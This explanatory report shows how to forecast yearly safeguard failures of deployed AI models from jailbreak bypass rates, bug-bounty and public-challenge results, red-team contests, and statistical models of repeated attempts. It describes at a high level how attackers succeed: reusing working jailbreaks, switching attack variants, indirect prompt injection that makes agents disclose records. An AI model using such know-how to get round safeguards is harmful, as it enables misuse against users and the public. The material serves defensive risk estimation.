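# Estimating how many safeguard failures a year a widely used AI system will have

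## The basic calculation and what counts as a failure

AI developers use safeguards to stop people from getting a model's help with serious harm, such as making a chemical weapon or attacking a power grid. They can train the model itself to refuse, or add a classifier, a separate model that reads requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. They can also monitor use and ban users' accounts. Developers usually combine several safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that uses six at once, including identity checks on new accounts and daily retraining against newly found weaknesses.

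People get past safeguards with jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that draw out help it should have withheld. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, conceded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any AI model. A developer can make a classifier stricter, but it will then wrongly block more harmless requests (false positives). For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately blocked many requests it thought were probably benign, and it still expected people to find some jailbreaks.

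If some failures are certain, the useful question is how many to expect in a given period. A failure rate that looks negligible in a test can mean dozens of failures over a year of heavy use.

### Attackers, attempts and bypass probability

The estimate needs four inputs. The attacker population, N, is the number of people or groups who try to get past the safeguards in a year for a given harmful purpose. The attempt frequency, k, is the average number of attempts each of them makes in that year, where an attempt is one try at getting a prohibited answer or action. The bypass probability, p, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The last input is adaptation: attackers learn and share what works, developers patch, and so the other three numbers move during the year. Leaving adaptation aside for a moment,

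expected failures per year = N × k × p

If 1,000 attackers each make 50 attempts in a year, and one attempt in 1,000 gets past the safeguards on average, the expected number of failures is 50 out of 50,000 attempts. This is the average over many imagined repetitions of the same year, so any actual year may have more or fewer. The numbers here are invented, as are those in the examples below unless a source is named.

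The expected number of failures is the sum of every attempt's probability of success. If all 50,000 attempts have the same probability, this is the same as multiplying that probability by 50,000. The attempts don't need to be independent, so the sum is still correct even though attackers constantly copy each other. Chen and Röllin (2013), in *Approximating dependent rare events*, a review of the mathematics, use the same sum for dependent and independent events. This is why the expected count is the natural place to start.

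The calculation is right only if p is an average over attempts, and it is easy to average over attackers by mistake. Suppose that in a year 990 casual attackers make 10 attempts each, with a one-in-10,000 chance of success per attempt, while 10 dedicated attackers make 1,000 attempts each, with a one-in-100 chance. The casual group produces about 1 failure a year and the dedicated group about 100. Someone who averaged p over the 1,000 people and multiplied by the 19,900 attempts would predict about 4. The people who try most are probably also the most skilled, so this mistake will tend to make the estimate too low.

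The calculation can account for adaptation by letting p vary from week to week. In the example with 50,000 attempts a year, suppose that one attempt in 10,000 succeeds in ordinary weeks, which gives 5 failures a year. Then a working jailbreak circulates for one week before the developer fixes it. About 960 attempts fall in that week. If a tenth of them use the jailbreak and it works half the time, it causes about 48 failures, nearly ten times as many as in the rest of the year. The length of the exposure window, from when a jailbreak comes into use until it is fixed, can therefore matter more than the value of p in ordinary weeks.

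### The chance of at least one failure

For some harms a developer cares less about the average than about whether any failure happens at all. That is a different quantity, and here independence does matter. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If K attempts are independent and p stays fixed, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself K times. The chance that at least one succeeds is whatever remains:

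P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, apply the formula with p = 0.01, meaning that each attempt has about a 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is about 60% with 90 attempts and about 98% with 400, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed. They warn that the formula may not describe attackers who adapt, or requests that differ in difficulty.

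The same formula gives the number of attackers who succeed, which is often more informative than the number of failures. If 100 attackers each make 400 attempts, and each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the expected number of failures is 400. If each attacker is willing to make 400 attempts but stops at the first success, the expected number is about 98, or one for nearly every attacker. N × k × p still holds in the second case if k is the average number of attempts each attacker actually makes (about 98) rather than the number they were willing to make.

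When there are many attempts and p is small, a simpler approximation can replace the power formula. If λ is the expected number of failures, the chance of no failures is close to e^(−λ), where e is about 2.718, and the number of failures approximately follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 9.5% when λ = 0.1, 63% when λ = 1, and 95% when λ = 3. When λ is small, this chance is nearly equal to λ. It can never exceed λ, whether or not the attempts are independent.

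How good is the shortcut? Chen and Röllin give a bound on its error for independent events, and when every attempt has the same p the bound comes to no more than p itself. For a bypass probability of one in a thousand, then, no probability computed from the Poisson distribution is off by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The approximation is not the weak link. Independence is, as three versions of the same year make clear, each with 50,000 attempts and 50 expected failures:

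| How the attempts are related | Expected failures | Chance of at least one | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each succeeds or fails independently | 50 | almost 100% | 7 |
| One year in ten, a shared method yields 500 failures; in other years there are none | 50 | 10% | 150 |
| All 50,000 succeed or fail together | 50 | 0.1% | 1,580 |

Chen and Röllin suggest a useful check, the ratio of the variance to the mean. The ratio is 1 for a Poisson count, and for the broad classes of dependent events they treat, the Poisson approximation is good when the ratio is close to 1. In the second row it is 450. Real attackers probably fall between the first row and the second, since some work alone and some share methods. A developer could therefore meet a target of "no more than 50 failures a year on average" with nine clean years and one year of 500 failures. A target of "a 90% chance of a clean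 year" doesn't limit the number of failures in the other years.

### Getting p from a test

The usual source for p is an attack success rate, the share of test attempts, or of test requests, that got past the safeguards in an evaluation. These two shares can differ greatly. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model, once each and without any jailbreak, and none succeeded. When they put each of the same requests to it 100 times, half of the requests succeeded at least once, according to an automated grader that scored how specific and convincing the answers were.

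If all 50 requests had been equally easy, that 50% would correspond to a bypass probability p of about 0.7% per attempt, some seventy times lower. Even this conversion is rough, because requests have unequal success rates. Using 50% as p in N × k × p, with k counting single attempts, would greatly overestimate the yearly failures. Using the 0% from the single-attempt test would underestimate them just as badly.

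The choice of grader can affect the result as much as the number of tries. A cruder check, which counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, put the share of requests that succeeded within 100 tries at 100%. One author's informal reading of the answers put it at about 42%. For one family of attacks in the same study, tested on three models, the success rate was 96.0% under the crude check and 2.7% under the stricter grader. When the researchers read 50 selected responses from one of the models, they found that 31 only restated the request. Repeated tries also magnify a grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes and each request gets 50 independent tries, it will report success on about 39.5% of requests even when the true figure is zero.

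*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attack success rate estimates an underlying probability, which has no definite meaning until the tester has fixed what counts as success, which harmful goals the test requests represent, and what resources the attacker has. The paper is about comparing one model or attack with another, but the point applies at least as strongly to a yearly forecast, which uses a rate measured under test conditions to predict failures in real use.

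Good safeguards create an extra difficulty, because a test of them may find no failures at all. Zero failures do not mean that p is zero. Suppose n independent trials all fail to get through. The largest p that remains reasonably compatible with that result is the one for which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, so that (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p the logarithm is close to −p, which leaves

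95% upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations on more than 30 patients with no complications. For the 50 requests that Llama 2 did not answer, the rule gives an upper bound of 6% on the chance that an attempt succeeds. At 6%, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 99.8%. So the clean result did not rule out what the repeated test later found.

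The rule also shows that supporting a low failure rate takes many trials. To keep expected failures at or below 0.5 a year from 50,000 attempts, p must be no more than one in 100,000, and supporting that with a test that finds no failures takes 300,000 trials. Those trials must also be representative and independent, which ten thousand variations on one weak prompt would not be. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any zero count how thorough the methods of detection were, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. For a safeguard test, the equivalent questions are whether the grader would have noticed a successful attack and whether the testers were as skilled and persistent as real attackers.

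Putting the upper bound on the failure rate into the yearly formula gives a ceiling on the expected number of failures, not a forecast. After 1,000 clean trials the bound is 0.3%, so for an assumed 50,000 attempts a year the ceiling is 150 failures. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) cautions that such bounds can backfire in later predictions and decisions, and advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative". Multiplying the worst plausible values of p, N and k gives a number that nobody believes. The candid approach starts from everything already known about the likely rate, updates it with the test results, and carries the whole range of uncertainty forward.

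### An answer, a reusable method and a completed harm

So far, "failure" has meant one attempt that yields prohibited help. People also use the word for the discovery of a jailbreak that works across a whole subject, and for the harm itself. Mixing these meanings makes estimates badly wrong.

Even a single prohibited answer can be classed as a failure in different ways. Nguyen and colleagues list four things a tester might count: a policy violation, a mere non-refusal, useful assistance towards a prohibited goal, and a demonstrated completion of the task. Anthropic similarly distinguishes among jailbreaks of its cybersecurity classifiers. A minor jailbreak gets answers to requests that the company blocks only as a safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks an entire class of such behaviours.

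A universal jailbreak should be counted separately because it makes an attacker's later attempts much more likely to succeed. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, argue that a non-expert gains significant uplift, meaning extra ability to do harm, only if the system answers the vast majority of the questions that come up along the way. The answers must also be detailed and, because a non-expert cannot check them, reliably accurate. Suppose a project needs answers to ten separate questions, and the attacker has to break through afresh for each one, at p = 0.01 per attempt. With 90 attempts per question, the chance of getting all ten answers is about 0.6%. With 400 per question, it is about 83%, but that takes up to 4,000 attempts, many of which the developer's monitoring might notice. An attacker with a universal jailbreak avoids nearly all of these attempts,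 because p is close to 1 on every question until the developer fixes the flaw.

Even after safeguards fail, an attacker may not cause harm. Clymer and colleagues use "misuse attempt" only when a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, so one such attempt could contain hundreds of attempts in the sense used here. The novice might collect every answer and still fail in the laboratory, or give up. Some answers also add nothing to what the attacker could already do. In a draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a famous software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before anyone else knew of it would rate as severe, but the same jailbreak producing the same output today would rate zero because every scanner already detects the flaw.

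The count of prohibited answers is still useful, but to estimate harms from it we also need at least the probability that the help was enough to matter and the probability that the attacker carried out the plan. For a few kinds of misuse, the prohibited answer can itself be the harm. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this may be true of harassment.

### What "universal" means

Researchers agree that universal jailbreaks are the ones to worry about, but they disagree on what counts as one. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a specific domain and yields highly detailed harmful information. Their bug bounty, a programme that paid outsiders to break the system, required participants to get answers to all ten set questions, but each answer needed only half the detail that an unrestricted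 model would give. Nobody met this standard, and nobody got more than six answers with a level of detail similar to the unrestricted model's. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which tested a later version of the system, kept the half-detail standard but set eight questions.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, sets a lower bar for coverage. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five domains, with 72 test requests in each. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues, who include staff of the UK AI Security Institute, sets a higher bar. It defines a universal jailbreak as a procedure, either automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns any question into a prompt whose answer is "the same as unrestricted access would provide".

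| Definition | Coverage | Quality of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, bounty test | All ten questions | At least half the detail of an unrestricted model |
| Timm and colleagues | More than 75% of requests in one domain | On topic, compliant, and at least half of a checklist of harmful details |
| Clymer and colleagues | Any question | Same as an unrestricted model |

A method that works at random on 80% of requests in a domain, with answers good enough for either of the first two tests, has about an 11% chance of passing all ten of the bounty's questions and about an 82% chance of clearing FAR.AI's threshold on 72 requests. Under the safety case's definition it is not universal, because it fails on one question in five. But an attacker with this method is plainly dangerous, since for most purposes an 80% success rate with unlimited retries is as good as full access. This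 is a reason to doubt that the strictest definition is the right one for counting risk, even though it is convenient for a mathematical model.

The count also depends on how many domains a jailbreak must work in. Most of the universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found by random search tended to work in a single domain, so requiring success in all five would have excluded many of them. Anthropic's June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a universal jailbreak more loosely, as one that can "very broadly bypass" the safeguards, and sets no threshold. The company's draft severity scale instead scores breadth by degrees, which seems more sensible, but a yearly estimate still needs a cutoff for what counts as a failure.

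The definition of a failure has already changed a published count. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's own account of the research, reports on a public challenge with eight questions. Four participants got detailed answers to all eight. The company judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and ruled that the other two did not meet its criteria. The challenge therefore produced one, two or four universal jailbreaks, depending on the definition. If each one circulated for a week and caused 48 failures, as in the example above, the estimate would be 48, 96 or 192 failures.

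## What bug bounties and public challenges measure

Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack its safeguards in several contests, including the public challenge that produced one, two or four universal jailbreaks. A bug bounty shows how much work it takes to find a universal jailbreak, whereas the bypass probability p describes a single attempt. In a yearly estimate, the rate at which people find universal jailbreaks indicates how often a new exposure window will open.

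### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic ran its first bounty with HackerOne, a company that organises bug bounties, and Sharma and colleagues published the results in early 2025. Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 applicants, based on their experience, available time and ethical judgment. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. They could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions they got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer. Anthropic paid out a total of $95,000. Of the 113 reports, nine had adequate answers to more than six questions, and none had adequate answers to all ten.

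Participants' effort is usually given as "over 3,000 hours", which is the cautious end of an estimate by Sharma and colleagues. They used usage logs, calibrated against participants' own reports, and estimated a mean of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

The count of zero also depended on a judgment about one report. The report first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues left it out because the classifier itself had worked. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a yearly estimate of safeguard failures should include such errors, since an attacker gains just as much from them as from a classifier's mistake.

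The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and was open to anyone. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days and shared $55,000. One of the four, a two-person team, had the universal jailbreak. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the two participants whose methods fell short of Anthropic's criteria had used several separate jailbreaks.

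Anthropic then rebuilt the classifiers in stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives bounty results for four versions, all tested on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight.

| Version | Queries by red-teamers | High-risk jailbreaks | Of these, universal |
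|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version, which also monitors the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Red-teamers, people engaged to find a system's weaknesses, attacked the production version for an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk jailbreak. Its rate of high-risk jailbreaks per query was a little more than a quarter of the last generation's. But if the two versions were equally vulnerable, and 14 jailbreaks fell at random across their combined 893,000 queries, there would still be about a 15% chance of finding at most one in the production version. The new classifiers may well be better, but these counts alone are weak evidence for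 it. The zero in the third row is even weaker evidence, because expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The bounty before the launch of Fable 5 concerned cyberattacks. SecurityWeek reported that it involved more than 1,000 hours of testing and produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model shows that participants in the public part of the bounty attacked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, fitted with similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5 itself. By 5 June they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believed represented "on the order of 1,000 hours". They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two jailbreaks that each worked on one of the simpler tasks. A private competition on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful.

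### Discoveries per hour

If testers discover nothing in H hours, the 95% upper bound on the discovery rate is about 3/H per hour (the rule of three). If they make one discovery, the 95% range for the expected number of discoveries is 0.025 to 5.57 under a Poisson distribution, and dividing both ends by H gives the range for the hourly rate.

| Programme | Hours | Universal jailbreaks | Rates compatible with the result |
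|---|---|---|---|
| First bounty | 3,000 | 0 | Up to 1 per 1,000 hours |
| Public challenge | 3,700 | 1 | 1 per 146,000 hours to 1 per 660 |
| Production version of the classifiers | 1,736 | 0 | Up to 1 per 580 hours |
| Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's | About 1,000 | 0 | Up to 3 per 1,000 hours |

If the public spends 100,000 hours a year trying to break a model's safeguards (2,000 people at 50 hours each), the last row is compatible with anything from 0 to 300 universal jailbreaks a year. If the effort behind that row was only 500 hours, which "on the order of 1,000" might allow, the upper figure is 600. The public challenge implies between 0.7 and about 150 a year, with a central estimate of 27. If 300 were discovered a year and each worked for a week, attackers would have nearly six to choose from at any one time, whereas at 0.7 a year they would have none in most weeks.

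All of this assumes that discoveries arrive at a steady rate, but in the public challenge all four successful participants finished in the last two days. A five-day contest would have recorded no successes. People learn how a safeguard behaves before they beat it, and the prize money, which Anthropic announced only on the third day, may have attracted more effort.

An average over all participants also doesn't show how quickly the best of them work. The four universal jailbreaks against the last-generation classifiers took an average of 27 hours of work, according to their finders. In the programmes with figures for both attempts and hours, participants made roughly 80 to 115 attempts an hour, so the 695,000 queries against that version probably took between 6,000 and 9,000 hours in total, or 1,500 to 2,100 hours per universal jailbreak. Both numbers can be right if most participants never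 succeed and a few succeed within a week. A forecast that uses only the average over all participants will be wrong if the share of these fast finders among real attackers differs from their share in the bounty.

Anthropic expected Fable 5's cyber safeguards to survive several days of continuous attack by top red-team experts, which is in line with the faster pace.

### Why the rates do not carry over to real use

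The system tested in the first bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, while the production version tested later refused 0.05%. A classifier that strict is harder to get past, so the first bounty's count of zero is weak evidence about any classifier that customers would tolerate.

Some conditions made the bounties harder than real attacks. Participants in the Fable 5 competitions could not rewind a conversation after the classifier blocked it, and they had no programming access to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks. Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could rewind and had up to 400 turns per task. SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public* reported that this attacker completed 5.4% of a set of short cyber tasks on Fable 5 and 56.6% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. Anthropic said most of these tasks were simple and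 unlike real cyberattacks.

Professional testers also made faster progress than the contestants. Within a few hours of getting access to Fable 5's final safeguards, the UK AI Security Institute had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. About two days later, its testers could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of an attack, but not reliably a whole one. The institute cautioned that its testing time doesn't show how robust Fable 5 is relative to other models, because it had to adapt its methods to a new setting. Even so, partial success within hours makes it unlikely that 1,000 hours of contest work had nearly exhausted the possibilities.

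Other conditions made the bounties easier than a real attack. Contestants in the public challenge had an automated grader that told them at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a poison would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week. In normal operation, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fixed weaknesses as they appeared. Contestants also risked nothing by being noticed, while a real attacker may lose an account after a few blocked requests and have to start again. We can't assume these advantages cancel out the disadvantages, because nobody has measured either.

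Results also depend on who takes part and why. Anthropic selected its first group partly for ethical judgment, which presumably excluded most of the people whose behaviour a misuse estimate is meant to predict. The largest prize in the later bounties was $35,000. An attacker who expects to earn more than that from a working jailbreak might work far longer, and one who can do the same harm without AI might not try at all. Prizes also affect when people stop. Sharma and colleagues noted that participants were paid as soon as their answers reached half the detail of an unrestricted model's, so stronger attacks may have been possible.

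Finally, a bounty counts only what people report. A participant who finds a universal jailbreak can keep it secret, sell it or publish it elsewhere, and someone who never joined the programme has no reason to tell the developer. Some results also take time to reach the public. Anthropic (2025) announced an invite-only bounty in May 2025, with rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When it ended, the company's update gave no findings. The four universal jailbreaks reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* were found against a previous-generation system guarding the same model, so at least some of them probably came from this programme. Anthropic's later summary of the first-generation classifiers mentions only one universal jailbreak.

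After restoring access to Fable 5, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme where researchers can report cyber jailbreaks in the model. This should bring in more of the jailbreaks people find outside organised contests. It will raise the number of reported jailbreaks even if the safeguards stay as strong as they were.

### Tests that count single attempts

Developers also test safeguards with large sets of ready-made attacks. To test the improved version of its first classifiers, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective known attacks. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%.

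The test shows that the classifiers stopped about 95% of the known attacks that got past the model's own training. But the 4.4% success rate depends on how Anthropic put the test together, and it could be too high or too low as the bypass probability p for real use. With p at 4.4%, 50,000 attempts a year would mean 2,200 failures. That could be too high because the set contained only prompts that worked on a model without safety training, and many real attempts are clumsier than these. An answer could also count as a success with a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted answer, while the bounty asked for half the detail. It could be too low because a real attacker who finds a prompt among the successful 4.4% will use it again and drop the rest, so his own success rate climbs towards 100%.

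Sharma and colleagues also replayed a tenth of the queries from the first bounty. About 14% succeeded against the model without classifiers and 0.5% with the prototype. Even a version with no safety training gave a good enough answer to only 16%. They thought this was probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers that the answers were no longer very harmful.

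In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that hosts red-teaming contests, ran one in which participants tried to make AI agents break the rules they had been given, for instance by disclosing a patient's records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people on 22 models, for $171,800 in prizes. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The paper's headline rate is 12.7%, because it divides by user sessions instead of attempts. Multiplying 12.7% by a yearly number of attempts would overestimate the failures nearly fourfold.

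Even 3.4% is a poor guide to misuse by a model's own users. In part of the contest, participants planted instructions in material that the agent would read, such as a web page. This technique, called indirect prompt injection, makes the user the victim. It succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks made directly in the chat.

At a failure rate of 3.4% per attempt, 50,000 attempts would yield 1,700 failures. At the public challenge's rate of one universal jailbreak per 300,000 chats, 50,000 chats would yield about 0.17 universal jailbreaks. A yearly estimate should include both individual failures and universal jailbreaks, which are methods that can be reused.

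### Known jailbreaks that still work

Attackers can sometimes reuse a known jailbreak instead of discovering a new one. 0DIN, a bounty programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks of many companies' models, tests the jailbreaks it has already received on each new release. Of these, 130 still worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5 (Hall, 2026, *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*). The Fable 5 figure is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to the model before 0DIN had finished testing.

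The fall from 130 to 91 suggests real improvement, but we can't tell how much of the further fall to 11 is due to the shortened test. Hall also doesn't give the size of the catalogue, which we would need to turn the counts into a success rate, or say what the 11 jailbreaks got the model to do. They may not have involved the subjects that Fable 5's classifiers guard. When an unnamed partner of Anthropic's tried 30 public jailbreaks on single harmful cyber requests, Fable 5 complied with none. The article also promotes 0DIN's scanner, a product for testing models against known attacks, so 0DIN has a commercial interest in a high count.

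Still, the method measures something the bounties miss, which is how many old jailbreaks still work. Rates per hour cover only the search for new jailbreaks, so an estimate based on them implicitly assumes that none work at the start of the year. If 11 old ones work on the day of release, the first exposure windows are open before anyone has spent an hour searching.

### More hours and more people

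Ten times the effort seems to find roughly ten times as many jailbreaks, when each success is counted individually. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a later Gray Swan contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On each of the 13 models, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of levelling off. For several models the success rate increased somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective strategy and were reusing it.

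Distinct methods should behave differently. Software bug bounties usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, and for good reason: the second report of the same flaw adds little. Suppose that a safeguard has a fixed set of flaws, and that flaw i has its own discovery rate r_i per hour. Then

expected number of distinct flaws found in H hours = sum over all flaws of (1 − e^(−r_i × H))

Each flaw can add at most 1 to the sum, however long the search goes on. Suppose a safeguard has one easy flaw, found at a rate of one per 1,000 hours, and 100 hard ones, each found at a rate of one per 100,000 hours. The first 1,000 hours should turn up about 1.6 flaws. Simple multiplication would then predict about 160 in 100,000 hours, but the formula gives 64, because the easy flaw is found early and later searchers increasingly rediscover what others have found. If jailbreaks work this way, the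 300 a year from the earlier calculation is too high even as an upper limit, at least for a safeguard that stays the same. A developer who keeps changing the model and its classifiers will remove some flaws and introduce others, so the search partly starts over.

The formula counts every hour equally, whoever works it. But someone who has run out of ideas can spend another 100 hours without much chance of success, while a newcomer may try something nobody else has thought of. Anthropic's early programmes loosely fit this pattern. In the first bounty, 183 people averaged about 26 hours each and found no universal jailbreak. In the public challenge, 339 people averaged about 11 hours each and found one. The safeguards and questions also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having more people.

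The agent contest gives better evidence of what an additional person can add. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of attackers and the success rate. Individual skill mattered more. They identified five families of nearly identical attacks that each worked in at least three scenarios, and four of the five each came from a single participant. The largest family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without the participant who produced that family, the contest's list of reusable methods would have lost its most widely applicable entry, while a thousand more casual users might have added little to the list.

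## Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Requests differ as much as attackers do. In Gray Swan's agent contest, the most widely applicable family of attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. An average success rate hides this variation, so using it to predict the results of repeated attempts is misleading. Developers need to predict far beyond their test results, since they may test a few thousand prompts and then serve billions.

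### When requests differ

If a model never answers one harmful request and answers another 20% of the time, the average success rate is 10%. An attacker who tries each request ten times can expect two successes, whether we use the average or the separate rates. N × k × p therefore still gives the right expected number of failures.

Using the average failure rate overestimates how many different requests an attacker breaks. If one request breaks on 20% of tries and the other never breaks, the average is 10%. After ten tries on each, the first request has an 89% chance of having broken at least once, so the expected number of broken requests is 0.89. Applying the at-least-one formula to the 10% average instead gives each request a 65% chance, or 1.3 broken requests in total. After 50 tries on each, the average implies that both have almost certainly broken, although only one can break. For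 an attacker who needs answers to ten separate questions, the number of different requests that break matters more than the total number of successes.

Estimating the bypass probability per attempt from a repeated test produces the opposite error, an underestimate. Nguyen and colleagues found that 100 tries per request broke half of their 50 requests, which implies a probability of about 0.7% per attempt if all requests were equally easy to break. If instead half of the requests broke on 20% of attempts and the other half never did, the test would give the same 50%, but the average probability would be 10% and the yearly number of failures about fourteen times higher. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the tester publishes the number of successes for each request.

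Real tests are very uneven. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran automated attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, using 7,826 harmful requests in 55 subcategories. On Fable 5, two subcategories had success rates of 5.8%, and eleven had rates that round to zero. If attackers spread their attempts evenly over all 55, the eight weakest would account for about half of the failures. (These shares are rough, because one type of attack covered only half of the subcategories.)

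The models also had different weaknesses. Requests to develop software exploits succeeded 8.6% of the time on Opus 4.8 and hardly ever on Fable 5, while requests for misinformation succeeded more often on Fable 5. Estimating yearly failures therefore requires knowing what attackers will ask for. Using a benchmark's average means assuming that attackers will make the same mix of requests as the benchmark.

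Success rates vary just as much between versions of one attack. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested 36 variants of an attack on Mistral-7B, a small open model, using 100 requests. The average variant succeeded on 16% of the requests and the best on 81%, but for every request, at least one variant succeeded. For a different attack, three variants succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of the requests, and on 88% between them. If their successes had been independent, the combined figure would have been 93%. So when one variant failed on a request, the next was only a little more likely to fail on it too, and an attacker who switches between variants will succeed on far more requests than one who uses only the best variant.

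### A Beta distribution of success rates

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single average with a distribution of success rates. They assume the rates follow a Beta distribution, with two parameters, α and β, that set its shape between 0 and 1. Its mean is α / (α + β), and a small α means many requests have rates close to zero.

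A request with success rate θ survives K independent tries with probability (1 − θ)^K. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of requests that survive, and the rest have broken:

share of requests broken within K tries = 1 − [Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + K)] / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + K)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For more than about 20 tries, a simpler form is usually accurate to within a percentage point:

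share broken within K tries ≈ 1 − C × K^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

Ten times as many tries therefore divides the unbroken share by 10^α. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, the average success rate is 9.1%, and the unbroken share shrinks by a factor of only 2.5 for each tenfold increase:

| Tries per request | Broken if all requests had the average rate | Broken under the Beta model |
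|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 74% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 89% |

A smaller α makes the later gains slower. (Feng and colleagues state the reverse in one passage about how many tries an attacker needs, but their own formula contradicts it.)

To fit the model, a tester puts each request to the system n times, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most probable. This handles requests with no successes better than treating each request's observed success rate as its true rate. A request with no successes in 100 tries could still have a success rate of up to 3%, by the rule of three. Using the observed rate of zero would predict that the request never succeeds, which underestimates what a persistent attacker can do.

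For the forecast itself, Feng and colleagues got their best results by starting from the share of requests that had already broken in the test:

share broken within K tries ≈ 1 − (1 − share broken within n tries) × (n / K)^α

If 100 tries broke 60% of the requests and α is 0.4, then 1,000 tries should break about 84%.

They tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with every combination of three automated attacks, two models and two graders. Using 100 tries per request, it predicted the share of requests broken within 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In the worst combination, it underestimated the share by about six points on average. With only 40 of the requests, its average error rose to 2.9 points.

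But these were easy conditions for a forecast. It covered only ten times as many tries as the test, and in every combination 1,000 tries broke at least 72% of the requests. Under a strong safeguard, the first 100 tries might break almost none of the requests, and the counts would then contain very little information about α.

The Beta model also implies that every request breaks eventually. Feng and colleagues extend it by letting a share π of requests never break, so the share of requests broken levels off at 1 − π. In the example with two requests, π is one half. Estimating π is hard because no practical test can distinguish an unbreakable request from one that breaks once in a million tries.

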